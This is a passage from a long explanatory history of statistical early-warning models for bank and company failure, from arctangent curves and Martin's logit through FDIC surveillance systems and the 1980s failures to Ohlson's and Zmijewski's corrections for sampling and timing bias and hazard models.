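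The table also provides a check on the curve's probabilities. At a cutoff of 90%, the rule caught none of the 38 weak banks of 1970–72 and cost about 16% more than examining everyone. If all examinations again count as equally expensive, this means that missing one weak bank cost as much as about nine and a half examinations. The formula then gives a cutoff of 9.5%, but 13% was cheaper in practice, apparently because the curve overstated the risk of fairly sound banks. By the same arithmetic, only about 4% of the banks that it gave probabilities between 10% and 13% became weak. The arctangent approaches zero very slowly, so even a bank with an excellent score of +5 gets a probability of 5%.

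### The shift between the two periods

The curve moved between the two periods. Its slope hardly changed, from −0.62 to −0.60, but the constant *a*₀ rose from −2.7 to −1.9. An average bank has a score of zero, so its estimated probability is

0.5 + (1/π) arctan(−2.7) = 11% in the first period, and
0.5 + (1/π) arctan(−1.9) = 15% in the second.

The estimate for the invented bank with a score of −3 rose from 28% to 47%. Korobow and colleagues attributed the shift to changes in banking practices and a harsher economy.

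This is an early measured example of drift, a change over time in how the predictors relate to the outcome. The constant was especially prone to drift because each bank's score depends on how it compares with others in the same year. If every bank lost a fifth of its capital, no bank's score would get worse. The constant therefore has to change to reflect any general decline, and its new value is unknown until the later ratings arrive. The ranking of banks can remain useful, but probabilities and cutoffs from a calm period will be too low in a bad one.

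The savings of 47% and 42% do not reflect this problem, because Korobow and colleagues chose each cutoff using the same banks and years on which they measured the savings. They had also chosen the six ratios for their performance on these data. The two simple rules did not have these advantages.

If supervisors had carried the first cutoff forward, they would have used a score of −0.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 18% on the second curve. That is between two rows of the table, so they would have caught roughly 75% to 93% of the weak banks of 1972–74, and the saving would probably have been between 26% and 42%. This is still better than either simple rule, though the choice of ratios still makes the model look better than it is.

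### Forecasts of later ratings

Korobow and colleagues recognised that the model needed a test on later years, but in 1976 only one year of new ratings was available. They estimated a curve on 1971–74, applied it to the accounts for 1974, and looked at which banks had low ratings in 1975:

| Estimated probability of a low rating in 1975–77 | Low rating in 1975 | First low rating in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
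| 0–20% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 20–40% | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| 40–60% | 17.3% | 6.9% |
| 60–80% | 16.1% | 6.5% |
| 80–100% | 41.5% | 19.5% |

The last column is the stricter test, because it leaves out banks that supervisors already knew were weak. The banks with the highest estimates were about 28 times as likely to be newly downgraded as those with the lowest, and they made up more than half of the new cases. These figures rest on few banks, however, as the percentages in the bottom row are consistent with 17 and 8 banks out of 41. The test also couldn't show whether the probabilities were accurate, because they covered three years and only one had passed.

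Korobow and Stuhr reported a fuller test in *The Relevance of Peer Groups In Early Warning Analysis* (1983). They had fitted a version with five ratios to accounts from 1972 and ratings from 1973–75, estimating a separate weight for each ratio and using each bank's actual outcome instead of a group's share. They applied it to the 1975 accounts of 298 member banks with assets of at least $300 million, of which 76 received low ratings in 1976–78.

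The 76 weak banks had an average estimated probability of 63%, compared with 32% for the others, so the model clearly separated the groups. But these averages imply that about 40% of all the banks would receive low ratings, and only about 25% did. The model's constant came from the years around the 1973–75 recession, but the model was applied during a recovery, so this time its estimates were too high.

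Using the ranking, supervisors would have had to review about half of the 298 banks to catch 66 of the 76 weak ones. If they had reviewed only the 60 banks ranked weakest, they would have caught 42. Many of these banks already had a problem rating by 1976, so the number of useful new warnings was smaller.

### Martin's logit

The 1976 article had suggested trying logit next. Statisticians had already described the method, and Delton Chesser had applied it to business loans in 1974. Logit uses each bank's actual outcome, so the researcher doesn't have to construct group shares, and it estimates the weights and the curve together. *Early warning of bank failure* (Martin, 1977) used it to predict bank failures.

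A logit treats the logarithm of the odds of failure as a weighted sum of the predictors:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ.

The odds are the chance of failing divided by the chance of surviving, so a probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. Solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ)),

which is always between 0 and 1, unlike the fitted values of Meyer and Pifer's linear regression.

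Each weight determines how much a one-unit increase in its predictor multiplies the odds of failure. If the weight on the capital ratio is −0.5, one more percentage point of capital multiplies the odds by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. A bank with a 2% chance of failing drops to 1.2%, and a bank with a 50% chance drops to 38%. The same improvement in capital lowers the riskier bank's chance of failure by more percentage points.

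No formula gives the best weights directly. The computer looks for the weights that make the observed failures and survivals as probable as possible, which means maximising

Σ [*y* ln P + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − P)],

where *y* is 1 for a bank that failed and 0 for one that survived. A failed bank to which the model gave a 20% chance adds −1.6 to this total, and one to which it gave a 1% chance adds −4.6, so the method penalises confident mistakes heavily. The computer starts with a guess, adjusts the weights, recalculates every bank's probability and repeats until the total stops improving. Each round requires a pass through the whole dataset, which was a considerable expense in the 1970s.

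Once the computer has found the best weights, the estimated probabilities add up exactly to the number of failures in the data, so the average estimate is correct for the years used in fitting, whatever the predictors. It may be wrong for later years, as the New York model's shifting constant had already shown.

### Martin's data and results

According to King and colleagues, Martin had 33,627 observations over seven years, while most researchers at the time were studying small samples of banks over two or three years. The literature review *Predicting Bank Failures* reports that his data covered about 5,700 banks, 58 of which he identified as failures.

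Because Martin kept all the surviving banks, failures were as rare in his data as in the industry he was studying. This limited what the model could learn about failing banks, since the 33,627 observations included only 58 failures, about as many as there were banks in Meyer and Pifer's entire fitting sample.

Martin began with 25 ratios in four groups: asset risk, liquidity, capital adequacy and earnings. He tried several combinations to see which fitted best, a procedure that King and colleagues say became standard. Capital, liquidity and profitability were the most significant predictors. He had no direct measure of bad loans, but two indirect measures, the amount banks set aside for loan losses and the concentration of their lending, were also significant.

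The New York score had measured largely the same qualities, which is some evidence that they reflect real differences between banks. The two studies are not entirely independent, since Martin worked on both and many of the same banks were in each. But he searched 25 ratios, so he was less likely to find predictors by chance than Meyer and Pifer, who searched 160 candidates.

### Discriminant analysis as a special case

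Martin also showed how logit relates to discriminant analysis, the method Altman and Sinkey had used. Whenever a linear discriminant function correctly describes two groups, a logit does too, but the reverse does not hold.

The algebra is short for a single ratio *x*, such as capital. Suppose *x* follows a bell curve among banks that will fail, with average μ₁, and another among survivors, with average μ₀, and both curves have the same standard deviation σ. If *b* is the base rate, the log odds of failure for a bank with ratio *x* are

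ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(*b* / (1 − *b*)) + [(*x* − μ₀)² − (*x* − μ₁)²] / 2σ².

When the squares are multiplied out, the two *x*² terms cancel, which leaves a constant plus *x* times (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ². That is a logit. If survivors average 8% capital and failing banks 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 points and a base rate of 0.5%, the result is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = −0.42 − 0.75*x*.

A bank with 8% capital has a 0.16% chance of failing. Because so few banks fail, the chance is only 1.5% even at 5% capital, a level typical of banks that fail.

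The *x*² terms cancel only if the two groups have the same spread. If failing banks vary more than sound ones, as they plausibly do, an *x*² term remains and no straight-line discriminant function is correct. A logit requires only that the log odds change in a straight line with the predictors, not that the groups have bell curves or equal spreads. A researcher who doubts the straight line can add *x*² as another predictor. A logit can also use yes-or-no predictors, such as whether a bank belongs to a holding company, which cannot follow a bell curve.

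The two methods classified Martin's banks about equally well, as one would expect, since both rank banks by a weighted sum of the same ratios and a user can move either cutoff to catch more failures or raise fewer false alarms. Martin concluded that the choice between them depends on the purpose, and that someone who only wants to sort banks into sound and unsound may be indifferent. A supervisor who wants to weigh the cost of an examination against the cost of a missed failure has a reason to prefer logit, because the comparison with *c*/(*c* + *m*) requires a probability.

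## Computer surveillance and the bank failures of the 1980s

US supervisors began screening banks by computer before Martin published his logit model. Two large national banks had failed, United States National Bank in 1973 and Franklin National Bank in 1974. After the first failure, the OCC hired the accounting firm Haskins & Sells to review its methods. The accountants recommended that examiners spend less time going through banks' assets, that banks report more, and that the OCC analyse the reports by computer.

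Computers had just become cheap enough to use for surveillance. In constant dollars, a unit of processing power on an IBM mainframe cost $25 in 1964, $9 in 1971 and 64 cents in 1979, according to *Off-Site Surveillance Systems*, a chapter of the FDIC's 1997 history of the banking crisis. Until the mid-1970s, examiners had simply compared a bank's latest Call Report with the one before.

### How the first systems scored a bank

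The OCC's National Bank Surveillance System began in 1975. Its main product was the Bank Performance Report, which compared a bank's ratios with benchmarks for similar banks so analysts could see which banks stood out.

The Federal Reserve's screen grew out of the New York research and also dates from the mid-1970s. It used 11 ratios, seven of which went into a composite score like that of Korobow and colleagues. The screen flagged a bank if its composite score or any of the 11 ratios fell below its own cutoff.

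A rule that flags a bank for failing any one of 11 cutoffs produces long lists. If each cutoff caught the weakest 5% of banks and the ratios were unrelated, 43% of all banks (1 − 0.95¹¹) would fail at least one. In practice, the same banks often fail several cutoffs, so the share would be lower, but *The Relevance of Peer Groups In Early Warning Analysis* confirms that the first list was usually far longer than the final one.

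The FDIC's Integrated Monitoring System, introduced in 1977, had the same trouble. It compared 12 ratios with fixed benchmarks for banks that examiners had last rated 1 or 2. In the first quarter of 1984, it gave "top-priority" flags to 2,758 of 7,400 banks (37%), including 100 of the 168 banks with at least $1 billion in assets. The FDIC later explained that the benchmarks probably ignored differences between large and small banks.

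CAEL replaced it at the end of 1985. The name is CAMEL without the M, because Call Reports do not measure management. CAEL was an expert system that applied specialists' rules instead of weights estimated from past outcomes. It tried to reproduce the rating an examiner would have given on the date of the Call Report. It compared 19 ratios with those of banks of similar size, turned them into four component ratings, and combined these into a score from 0.50 (best) to 5.49 (worst), using weights that analysts had chosen by judgement.

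Each quarter the FDIC adjusted the component ratings to match the spread of ratings that examiners had given over the previous year. If examiners had rated 10% of a peer group 4 or 5 for asset quality, for example, CAEL would give about the weakest 10% a 4 or 5. This kept CAEL in line with examiners' standards, but it also meant that the share of banks rated weak depended on the previous year's exams. If every bank's loans got worse at once, CAEL would not rate more banks as weak until examiners had done so. The New York model's constant had lagged behind events for a similar reason.

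The FDIC then compared each bank's score with its last examination rating. Banks with a large predicted downgrade, usually 1% to 3% of those scored, went on a review list, and regional staff had to follow up or explain in writing why they disagreed.

CAEL's warning list was short and fairly precise. Between 1987 and 1994, examiners downgraded 52% of the banks for which CAEL predicted a downgrade within six months, against 16% of comparable banks overall. But CAEL caught only 715 of 2,867 downgrades, or 25%, and it did not score banks rated 1, some of which fell straight to a 3. The 52% may also slightly overstate its accuracy, since examiners are likely to look harder for trouble at banks on a warning list.

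In *Using Financial Data to Identify Changes in Bank Condition* (1988), Whalen and Thomson compared their models with a harder standard than a random choice of banks, the assumption that each bank's rating had not changed since its last examination. They fitted logits to 70 examination ratings of 58 banks around Cleveland, to separate banks rated 3 or worse from the rest. Using only the ratio of bad loans to capital, and a 50% cutoff, the logit classified 87.1% correctly, the same as the no-change assumption. Using four ratios raised the figure to 90%, but on the same banks used to estimate the weights. The no-change assumption can never warn of a deterioration, though, and overall accuracy again does not reflect this weakness. The agencies later adopted SEER and SCOR, systems with weights estimated from past outcomes.

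### Fewer examinations

With the new systems, examiners visited banks less often. OCC examinations fell 47%, from 5,426 in 1976 to 2,886 in 1977, mainly because the agency lengthened the interval between visits from 12 to 18 months. In the early 1980s, officials used computer analysis to help justify even fewer visits, and therefore fewer examiners. By 1985 the FDIC allowed up to five years between examinations of highly rated banks with less than $300 million in assets.

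Staff cuts were another cause. The Carter and Reagan administrations both wanted a smaller federal workforce, and the OCC and FDIC froze hiring in 1981. Between 1979 and 1984 each agency lost about a fifth of its field examiners, according to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*. Meanwhile the number of banks rated 4 or 5 rose from 217 in 1980 to 1,140 in 1985.

The average interval between examinations rose from 379 days in 1979 to 609 in 1986. The agencies had meant to shift effort from sound banks to weak ones, and the interval grew most for banks rated 1, the soundest, from 392 days to 845. But it also grew for banks rated 5, the weakest, from 257 days to 313. The cuts were deepest in Texas, where the number of examinations per year fell by half between 1983 and 1985, to about 600, just before the state's banks began to fail in large numbers.

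Over 1,600 banks failed or needed FDIC assistance between 1980 and 1994. Two years before failure, 36% of them still had a rating of 1 or 2. Old ratings explain part of this, but the share is still 26% when counting only ratings less than a year old. Detection improved once examiners returned in greater numbers. Excluding stale ratings, frauds and a few other special cases, the FDIC found that 28% of failures in 1980–86 had gone undetected two years ahead, compared with 12% in 1987–94. Widespread awareness of the crisis by the later period probably helped too.

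The FDIC called the reduction in examiners "a public policy failure". It thought that more frequent examinations would have caught problems earlier and reduced losses, but conceded that nobody could prove this. The OCC's *Evolution of Bank Supervision* similarly concludes that off-site monitoring could complement examinations but not replace them. Whalen and Thomson had recommended using off-site monitoring to decide which banks to examine first. In 1991 Congress restored annual examinations for most banks.

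The cuts in examinations also made every screening system that relied on Call Reports less able to predict trouble, because examiners' visits help to keep those reports accurate. The same can happen today with any model whose inputs depend on human checking. If its owners check less because it has performed well, its past results are no longer a guide to how it will perform.

### Condition and risk-taking

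The FDIC later asked why its systems had given so little notice. Its researchers took banks that existed in 1982 and compared those that failed in 1986 or 1987 with those that survived. They looked first at measures of a bank's present condition, here as percentages of assets:

| | Survivors, 1982 | Future failures, 1982 | Future failures, 1984 | Future failures, 1985 | Just before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
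| Equity | 8.84 | 8.29 | 6.85 | 4.86 | 1.54 |
| Net income | 1.01 | 0.86 | −0.77 | −2.71 | −5.44 |
| Nonperforming loans | 1.44 | 2.30 | 5.05 | 8.87 | over 12 |

In 1982 the banks that would later fail had good capital and decent profits. Their nonperforming loans, those on which borrowers had fallen seriously behind, were already 60% higher than the survivors', but still too low to alarm an examiner. By 1985 the failing banks were easy to identify, but there was little time left to act.

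By contrast, the gaps between future failures and survivors on most measures of risk-taking hardly changed from 1982 to 1986. In 1982 the future failures had 59.8% of their assets in loans, compared with 49.6% at the survivors. They earned more interest and fees on each dollar lent (8.9 cents against 7.0) and paid their staff about 6% more. The exception was asset growth. The future failures grew faster than the survivors in 1982 (13.9% against 12.1%), but by 1986 they were shrinking by 5.5% a year.

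Regulators interviewed by the FDIC described a sequence that fits these figures. A bank first lends aggressively for up to two years. The new loans bring in fees and have not had time to go bad, so profits and capital look excellent, and managers point to them if a supervisor asks questions. Over the next year or two, loans begin to go bad and the bank uses one-off gains to prop up its income. In the last stage, which may take a year, losses use up its capital. A model based on low capital and poor profits will easily detect the last stage but may rate a bank in the first stage as healthy.

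The FDIC had built a second system in the mid-1980s to catch the first stage. Its growth-monitoring system ranked banks against their peers on the growth of assets and on the levels and trends of loans, volatile funding and equity. Analysts reviewed the fast-growing banks with the highest scores. The FDIC later sorted all banks by their scores for December 1984 and looked at where the failures of each later year had been. A score with no information would put 10% of them in every tenth:

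| Year of failure | Share of failures from the lowest-scoring tenth | Share from the highest-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 39% | 8% |
| 1986 | 19% | 4% |
| 1987 | 13% | 21% |
| 1988 | 9% | 20% |
| 1989 | 7% | 22% |

Slow growth predicted failure within two years, while fast growth predicted failure after three or more. A single model fitted to failures at all these horizons would give growth a weight near zero and miss both patterns. Modelers therefore have to choose a forecasting horizon before judging whether a predictor works.

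The score's weights were less successful. The system gave asset growth a weight of 0.67 and loan growth none, but when the researchers fitted a logit model to later rating downgrades, loan growth was a significant predictor and asset growth was not.

### Splitting banks into risk groups

To find early signs of risk more systematically, the FDIC's researchers borrowed a method from epidemiology, where doctors compare heart attack rates among smokers and non-smokers without modelling how arteries narrow. Using accounts from 1980, 1982, 1984, 1986 and 1988, they compared banks that failed four or five years after each of those years with banks that never failed.

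They ranked the banks on nine ratios, one at a time, and cut each ranking into fifths. They then chose the ratio that best separated failures from survivors, using the chi-square statistic. In 1988 the fifth of banks with the highest ratio of loans to assets held 2,143 of the 10,707 banks, so if lending made no difference it should have had about 27 of the 133 failures. It had 72. Chi-square adds up the squared gaps between actual and expected numbers, each divided by the expected number, and comes to 98 for this cut. Separating the top two fifths from the rest gave only 75, so the researchers cut below the top fifth. They repeated the search within each of the two groups:

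| Group of banks, 1988 | Banks | Failures, 1992–93 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banks | 10,707 | 133 | 1.24% |
| **Top fifth by loans to assets** | 2,143 | 72 | 3.36% |
| Of these, top fifth by average salary | 492 | 38 | 7.72% |
| Of these, all others | 1,651 | 34 | 2.06% |
| **Other four fifths by loans to assets** | 8,564 | 61 | 0.71% |
| Of these, riskiest fifth by return on assets | 1,650 | 35 | 2.12% |
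| Of these, all others | 6,914 | 26 | 0.38% |

This is nearly a decision tree, one of the standard methods of machine learning. A modern program also starts with all the cases, finds the best single cut, and repeats the search within each resulting group. It can search hundreds of ratios and cut each at any value, whereas the FDIC's researchers considered only four places to cut and kept to nine ratios because the work took so long. A modern user would also test the tree on banks held back from the search and remove branches that did not help there. The FDIC measured its failure rates on the same banks it had used to choose the cuts. The 7.72% comes from the best of 28 possible cuts in a group with only 72 failures, so it is probably too high.

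The method shows that high salaries were strongly related to failure among the banks with the most loans (chi-square of 40) but hardly at all among the rest (chi-square of 9). An ordinary logit would miss this difference, because a given rise in salaries multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor in both groups unless the researcher adds a term for the combination of salaries and loans.

Loans to assets was the best predictor in every cohort after the researchers dropped one competing variable. Banks in the top fifth by this ratio were at least twice as likely to fail as the average bank, but nearly all of them survived. The FDIC reported that more than 95% never failed, which is correct for the 1980 and 1988 cohorts, but the share was between 92% and 93.5% in the other three. To catch 80% of the failures in the 1988 cohort, supervisors would have had to flag 3,793 banks, 35% of the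 total, and fewer than 3% of those failed in the period. Risk-taking can identify banks to watch years before they might fail, but most banks that take such risks survive.

The second cut was much less stable than the first:

| Cohort | Failure rate, all banks | Failure rate, top fifth by loans to assets | Next-best predictor within that fifth | Next-best predictor among other banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
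| 1980 | 1.5% | 3.6% | Interest and fees on loans | Loan growth |
| 1982 | 2.5% | 6.8% | Interest and fees on loans | Interest on loans |
| 1984 | 2.9% | 8.2% | Asset growth | Return on assets |
| 1986 | 2.3% | 6.5% | Return on assets | Return on assets |
| 1988 | 1.2% | 3.4% | Average salary | Return on assets |

Some of the change between cohorts was chance. In the top fifth for 1984, asset growth had a chi-square of 40.4 and loan growth 40.3, so one or two different failures would have reversed their order. Decision trees are known for this weakness, because each cut depends on the ones before it. But some of the change was real. Interest and fees had chi-squares of 52 and 67 in the first two cohorts, then 8, 1 and 8, all below the 9.5 that an unrelated ratio would exceed one time in 20. A supervisor who relied on the 1980 tree in 1984 would have been using a warning sign that no longer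 worked.

### Large deposits and Texas

The researchers dropped a competing predictor, the share of a bank's funding that came from deposits above $100,000. Such deposits were above the insurance limit, so their owners had a reason to withdraw them at the first bad news, and the ratio looked like a sensible measure of unstable funding. It was the best predictor in the 1984 and 1986 cohorts, ahead of loans to assets, but in 1980 and 1982 it had not appeared even as a second-level predictor.

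The researchers suspected that the large-deposit ratio was a proxy for location. Texas did not let banks open branches, so its banks had fewer ways to gather small deposits and relied on large ones. In 1980, 63% of Texas banks were in the top two fifths for large deposits. By 1984, after the state's banks had grown by two-thirds, the share was 84%, and by 1986 it was 89%. Texas banks then failed in large numbers. The researchers concluded that a high ratio mainly indicated that a bank was in Texas, and they dropped the ratio.

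If the modelers had kept the regional marker, the model would have looked more accurate on the failures of the late 1980s, but examiners relying on it would have gone to the wrong banks if the next crisis began in another region. A program today that chooses among hundreds of ratios can pick up a regional marker in the same way, and its users may not know the industry well enough to notice. One safeguard is to fit the model without data from one region and then test whether the predictor still works there.

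The FDIC's researchers showed where Texas banks ranked on the large-deposit ratio, but not whether the ratio separated failures from survivors within Texas or outside it. The ratio may therefore have measured both geography and risk. The FDIC's growth score included a broader measure of volatile funding, which counted large deposits. In a logit model on 1988 data, that broader measure was a significant predictor of downgrades three years later.

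### Banks removed by their later fate

The failure rates in these tables also depend on which banks the researchers left out. To have two clear groups, they dropped any bank that failed before the fourth year, failed after the fifth, disappeared in a merger, or opened during the period. But nobody in 1984 could have known which banks would merge by 1989, so this is leakage. The effect is large, since the 1984 cohort had 11,479 banks, while the test of the growth score, which started from the same date, had 14,669.

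The missing banks include many of the hard cases, such as weak banks that found a buyer, so the groups look easier to separate than they were. However, some flagged banks would have failed a year too early or too late to count, so a warning was somewhat more likely to be followed by failure at some point than the table indicates. Hazard models, which follow each bank for as long as it exists, later made it possible to keep such banks in the data.

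### Thomson's test on later years

Bank failures were so common by the mid-1980s that a researcher could fit a model to one year's failures and still have plenty left to test it on. James Thomson did this in *Predicting Bank Failures in the 1980s* (1991), using 1,736 surviving banks and the failures from July 1984 to June 1989. His logit model had 16 predictors, including capital after subtracting bad loans, loans to insiders, and local economic conditions. He excluded accounts dated less than six months before a bank failed, because regulators might not have received them yet and because failing banks make their last reports look better than they should.

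Thomson's results at different times before failure agree with the FDIC's. Up to 30 months before failure, banks with more capital were less likely to fail. Beyond that the relationship disappeared, and at 36 to 42 months banks with more capital were significantly more likely to fail. He suggested that banks in early trouble sell assets that have risen in value and keep those that have fallen, which raises their reported capital. A high ratio of loans to assets increased the risk of failure at all times up to four years ahead.

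He then fitted the model to accounts from June 1984 and failures in 1985, and applied the same weights to later accounts, as a supervisor would have had to do:

| Accounts from June | Failures in | Failures missed | Survivors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1986 | 53% | 0.9% |
| 1986 | 1987 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 1988 | 28% | 2.1% |
| 1988 | First half of 1989 | 22% | 1.7% |

If 2% of banks fail in a year, roughly the rate in 1988, the error rates in the third row would give a precision of about 42%. That is far better than most models of rare failures achieve, but it is too high because Thomson chose only survivors that had lasted until 1989 and filed every report. The test therefore leaves out healthy-looking banks that merged and banks that struggled and missed filings. The same survivors also appear in every row.

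When Thomson used a single year's accounts to predict failures two to four years later, his model missed 53% to 75% of them and flagged 2% to 3% of survivors. These figures probably understate how well it ranked the banks. Thomson divided the survivors at random into two groups of 868 and reported the same cutoff for both, but for June 1984 the model flagged 10.5% of the group used for fitting and only 1.8% of the other. Chance would not produce such a gap, and overfitting would normally make the model flag more of the second group. The later tests seem in effect to have used a stricter cutoff, which would raise the number of missed failures. Thomson pointed out that a lower cutoff would catch more failures.

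The model missed fewer failures as it got older, which Thomson called "somewhat curious" but did not explain. Regulators may have had more insolvent banks than they had money or staff to close, and so closed them later. The banks that failed in 1988 and 1989 would then have been in worse condition at the time of their last accounts, and easier to recognise.

Thomson's results for economic variables give this some support. Other things being equal, banks in counties with high unemployment were less likely to fail, the opposite of what one would expect if failure meant insolvency. He argued that closing banks is politically harder in a depressed region that already has many insolvent ones. If he was right, a model fitted to closures reflects how regulators behave as well as how banks get into trouble, and its weights can go out of date when closure policy changes.

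## Corrections to sampling and timing, 1980 to 2001

Like Meyer and Pifer, researchers who studied company failure had started with small paired samples. From 1980 they examined how they had built these samples and found faults in the dates of the accounts, the share of failures, and the use of only one year's accounts for each company. Models of bank failure and many recent machine-learning models have the same faults.

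### Accounts published after the bankruptcy

A company that closes its books on 31 December may publish its accounts in March or April. A company in serious trouble often takes longer, because its managers and auditors disagree about what its assets are worth. It might file for bankruptcy on 1 March and publish its December accounts in June. A researcher collecting the data years later would find accounts dated two months before the bankruptcy and use them to predict it, although no lender could have seen them in time. The late accounts may also include losses that the company recognised only because it had gone bankrupt.

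Predicting a bankruptcy from accounts published after it is leakage. In *Financial Ratios and the Probabilistic Prediction of Bankruptcy* (1980), the accounting researcher James Ohlson pointed out that earlier studies had not checked when accounts became public. They had mostly taken figures from reference manuals that gave the financial year but no publication date. Ohlson used the annual reports that companies file with the US securities regulator, which show when each company released its accounts. If a company had gone bankrupt before releasing its latest accounts, he used the previous year's. The accounts he used were about 13 months old on average when the companies went bankrupt, compared with seven and a half months in Altman's sample.

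Ohlson's data covered 105 industrial companies that went bankrupt between 1970 and 1976 and 2,058 that did not. He fitted a logit model with nine predictors. One was size, measured by total assets adjusted for inflation. Two concerned debt: the ratio of debts to assets, and whether debts exceeded assets. Four concerned performance: profit relative to assets, cash from operations relative to debts, the change in profit, and whether the company had lost money two years running. The other two compared short-term assets with short-term debts. Smaller companies were more likely to fail. Altman could not have found this because he had paired bankrupt companies with surviving ones of similar size.

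With a 50% cutoff, the model classified 96.1% of companies correctly and made 84 errors. Flagging no companies would have done almost as well, with 95.1% correct and 105 errors. The sum of the two error rates was lowest at a cutoff of 3.8%, where the model missed 13 of the 105 bankruptcies (12.4%) and flagged about 358 survivors (17.4%), so its precision was about 20%.

Ohlson's model made errors several times as often as Altman's score did on its original sample, although both were tested on the companies used to fit them. The samples differ in other ways, but Ohlson's use of older accounts is a plausible reason for much of the gap. His error rates are closer to what a lender could have achieved.

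Banks' financial reports also arrive late. Thomson noted that regulators might not have a Call Report for up to 70 days after its date, so the report for 31 December might not have been available before a bank closed in mid-February. Corrections cause a similar problem that is harder to notice. If examiners force a bank to restate its bad loans and a database stores the new figure under the old date, a model trained on that database learns from what the examiners found later. To avoid these problems, researchers need to record when each figure became available and use only the figures available on the date of each forecast.

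### Samples with too many failures

Most early studies matched each failed company with one that survived, so half the companies in their samples had failed. Mark Zmijewski, another accounting researcher, examined the consequences in *Methodological Issues Related to the Estimation of Financial Distress Prediction Models* (1984). According to *On the choice based sample bias in probabilistic bankruptcy prediction* (Skogsvik and Skogsvik, 2013), he found matched pairs in about 70% of earlier studies. Because failure is much rarer in practice, a model fitted to such a sample overestimates every company's probability of failure.

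For a logit, the repair takes one subtraction. Let *b* be the base rate and *x* a bank's accounts. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that this bank will fail:

true odds = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × L(*x*),

where L(*x*) is how many times as common accounts like *x* are among failing banks as among survivors. Now suppose a researcher builds a sample in which a share *s* of the banks failed. In that sample,

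sample odds = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × L(*x*).

L(*x*) is the same in both equations if the researcher drew the failures at random from all failures and the survivors at random from all survivors. Dividing one equation by the other removes it:

true odds = sample odds × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] / [*s* / (1 − *s*)].

A logit estimates the logarithm of the odds, so the multiplication becomes a subtraction from the constant:

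corrected constant = estimated constant − ln{[*s* / (1 − *s*)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)]}.

The weights on the ratios stay as they are.

Suppose 30 of a country's 6,000 banks fail and a researcher compares them with 30 survivors. The true odds of failure for an average bank are 30 to 5,970, or 1 to 199, and the odds in the sample are 1 to 1. The researcher should subtract ln 199, about 5.3, from the constant. Equivalently, each bank's odds should be divided by 199:

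| Probability from the balanced sample | True probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 33% |

A score of 50% therefore means the bank is about as risky as the average bank, and even a bank with a score of 99% will probably survive.

The failure rate in Ohlson's sample was much closer to the real one than in a paired sample, but it was still too high. The sample included 105 bankruptcies over seven years, or about 15 a year. If his surviving firms were roughly all the companies of their kind, about 0.7% failed in a typical year, compared with 4.9% of his sample. Dividing the odds by seven to correct for this turns his best cutoff of 3.8% into a yearly risk of about 0.6%.

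Zmijewski instead gave the survivors more weight in the estimation, so that the sample had the same proportions of failures and survivors as the population. The uncorrected probabilities were clearly wrong, but the correction had little effect on which predictors were significant or on the overall classification rates. Skogsvik and Skogsvik add that the significance tests seem reliable if the sample has at least 40 failures.

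### What the correction leaves unrepaired

The subtraction lowers every bank's odds by the same factor, so the banks' order and the AUC stay the same. The correction also requires a value for *b*, and nobody knows next year's failure rate. If 2% of banks fail instead of 0.5%, a bank that scores 50% in the balanced sample has a 2% chance of failing, four times the estimate in the table.

The correction is exact only when survivors are drawn at random, so it does not fully correct a matched sample. Adjusting the constant cannot recover the effects of size, age and location that Meyer and Pifer's pairing hid. Even 30 randomly drawn survivors would provide little information about the variety among 5,970 sound banks, which are the source of the false alarms.

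Machine-learning researchers often rebalance their samples by discarding survivors, duplicating failures or giving failures extra weight, because many algorithms otherwise learn to predict that nothing will fail. Rebalancing inflates the estimated probabilities of failure just as paired samples did. The same correction works well after random discarding, but it is less reliable when researchers add synthetic failures, made by blending the figures of real ones, because these change L(*x*).

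Rebalancing also sets a cutoff implicitly. If a researcher makes the groups equal and then flags banks above 50%, the flagged banks are those whose true probability of failure is above the base rate. By the rule *c* / (*c* + *m*), with a base rate of 0.5%, this cutoff is best only if a missed failure costs 199 times as much as a false alarm. A supervisor might accept that ratio, but should choose it deliberately. With an accurate probability, the supervisor can move the cutoff instead of rebalancing.

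Skogsvik and Skogsvik suggest that Ohlson's more realistic sample may have helped his model stay accurate for longer. But in *Bankruptcy classification errors in the 1980s*, Begley, Ming and Watts (1996) found that his model still did worse on bankruptcies of the 1980s, as did Altman's, even with re-estimated weights.

### Companies with missing accounts

Zmijewski also studied what happens when researchers drop companies with incomplete data. Troubled companies are more likely to file late or leave items out, so dropping them removes failures more often than survivors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies fail, and half of these have incomplete accounts, compared with 5% of the survivors:

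| | Complete accounts | Incomplete accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 10 | 10 |
| Survive | 931 | 49 |
| Failure rate | 1.1% | 17% |

A researcher who keeps only companies with complete accounts will estimate a failure rate of 1.1%, although the true rate is 2%. The model cannot score the excluded companies, which have by far the highest risk. Zmijewski corrected for this by estimating a second equation for whether a company had complete data, jointly with the equation for failure. He found a bias but little effect on classification rates, as he had for the share of failures in the sample.

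Missing data is probably a smaller problem for banks, because the law requires them to file financial reports. Thomson removed about 2% of failed banks and 4% of survivors because their reports had gaps or errors. Modelers today can often keep incomplete records and add a predictor that marks the missing item, so the model can learn from the fact that it is missing.

### The chance of failing, given survival so far

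A logit for failure within two years treats a bank that closes after a month the same as one that closes after 23 months. It also has no good way to classify a bank that merges halfway through that period. Medical researchers had faced both problems in studies of how long patients live, and they solved them with hazard models.

A hazard is the chance of failing in a period, given survival until then. If a bank's hazard is 1% in the first year, 3% in the second and 2% in the third, its chance of surviving all three is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 94%. A bank that merges after two years counts as surviving those two years and then leaves the data. Statisticians call such a record censored, and researchers can use it without assuming what would have happened to the bank had it not merged.

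The statistician David Cox proposed the most popular version in 1972:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ).

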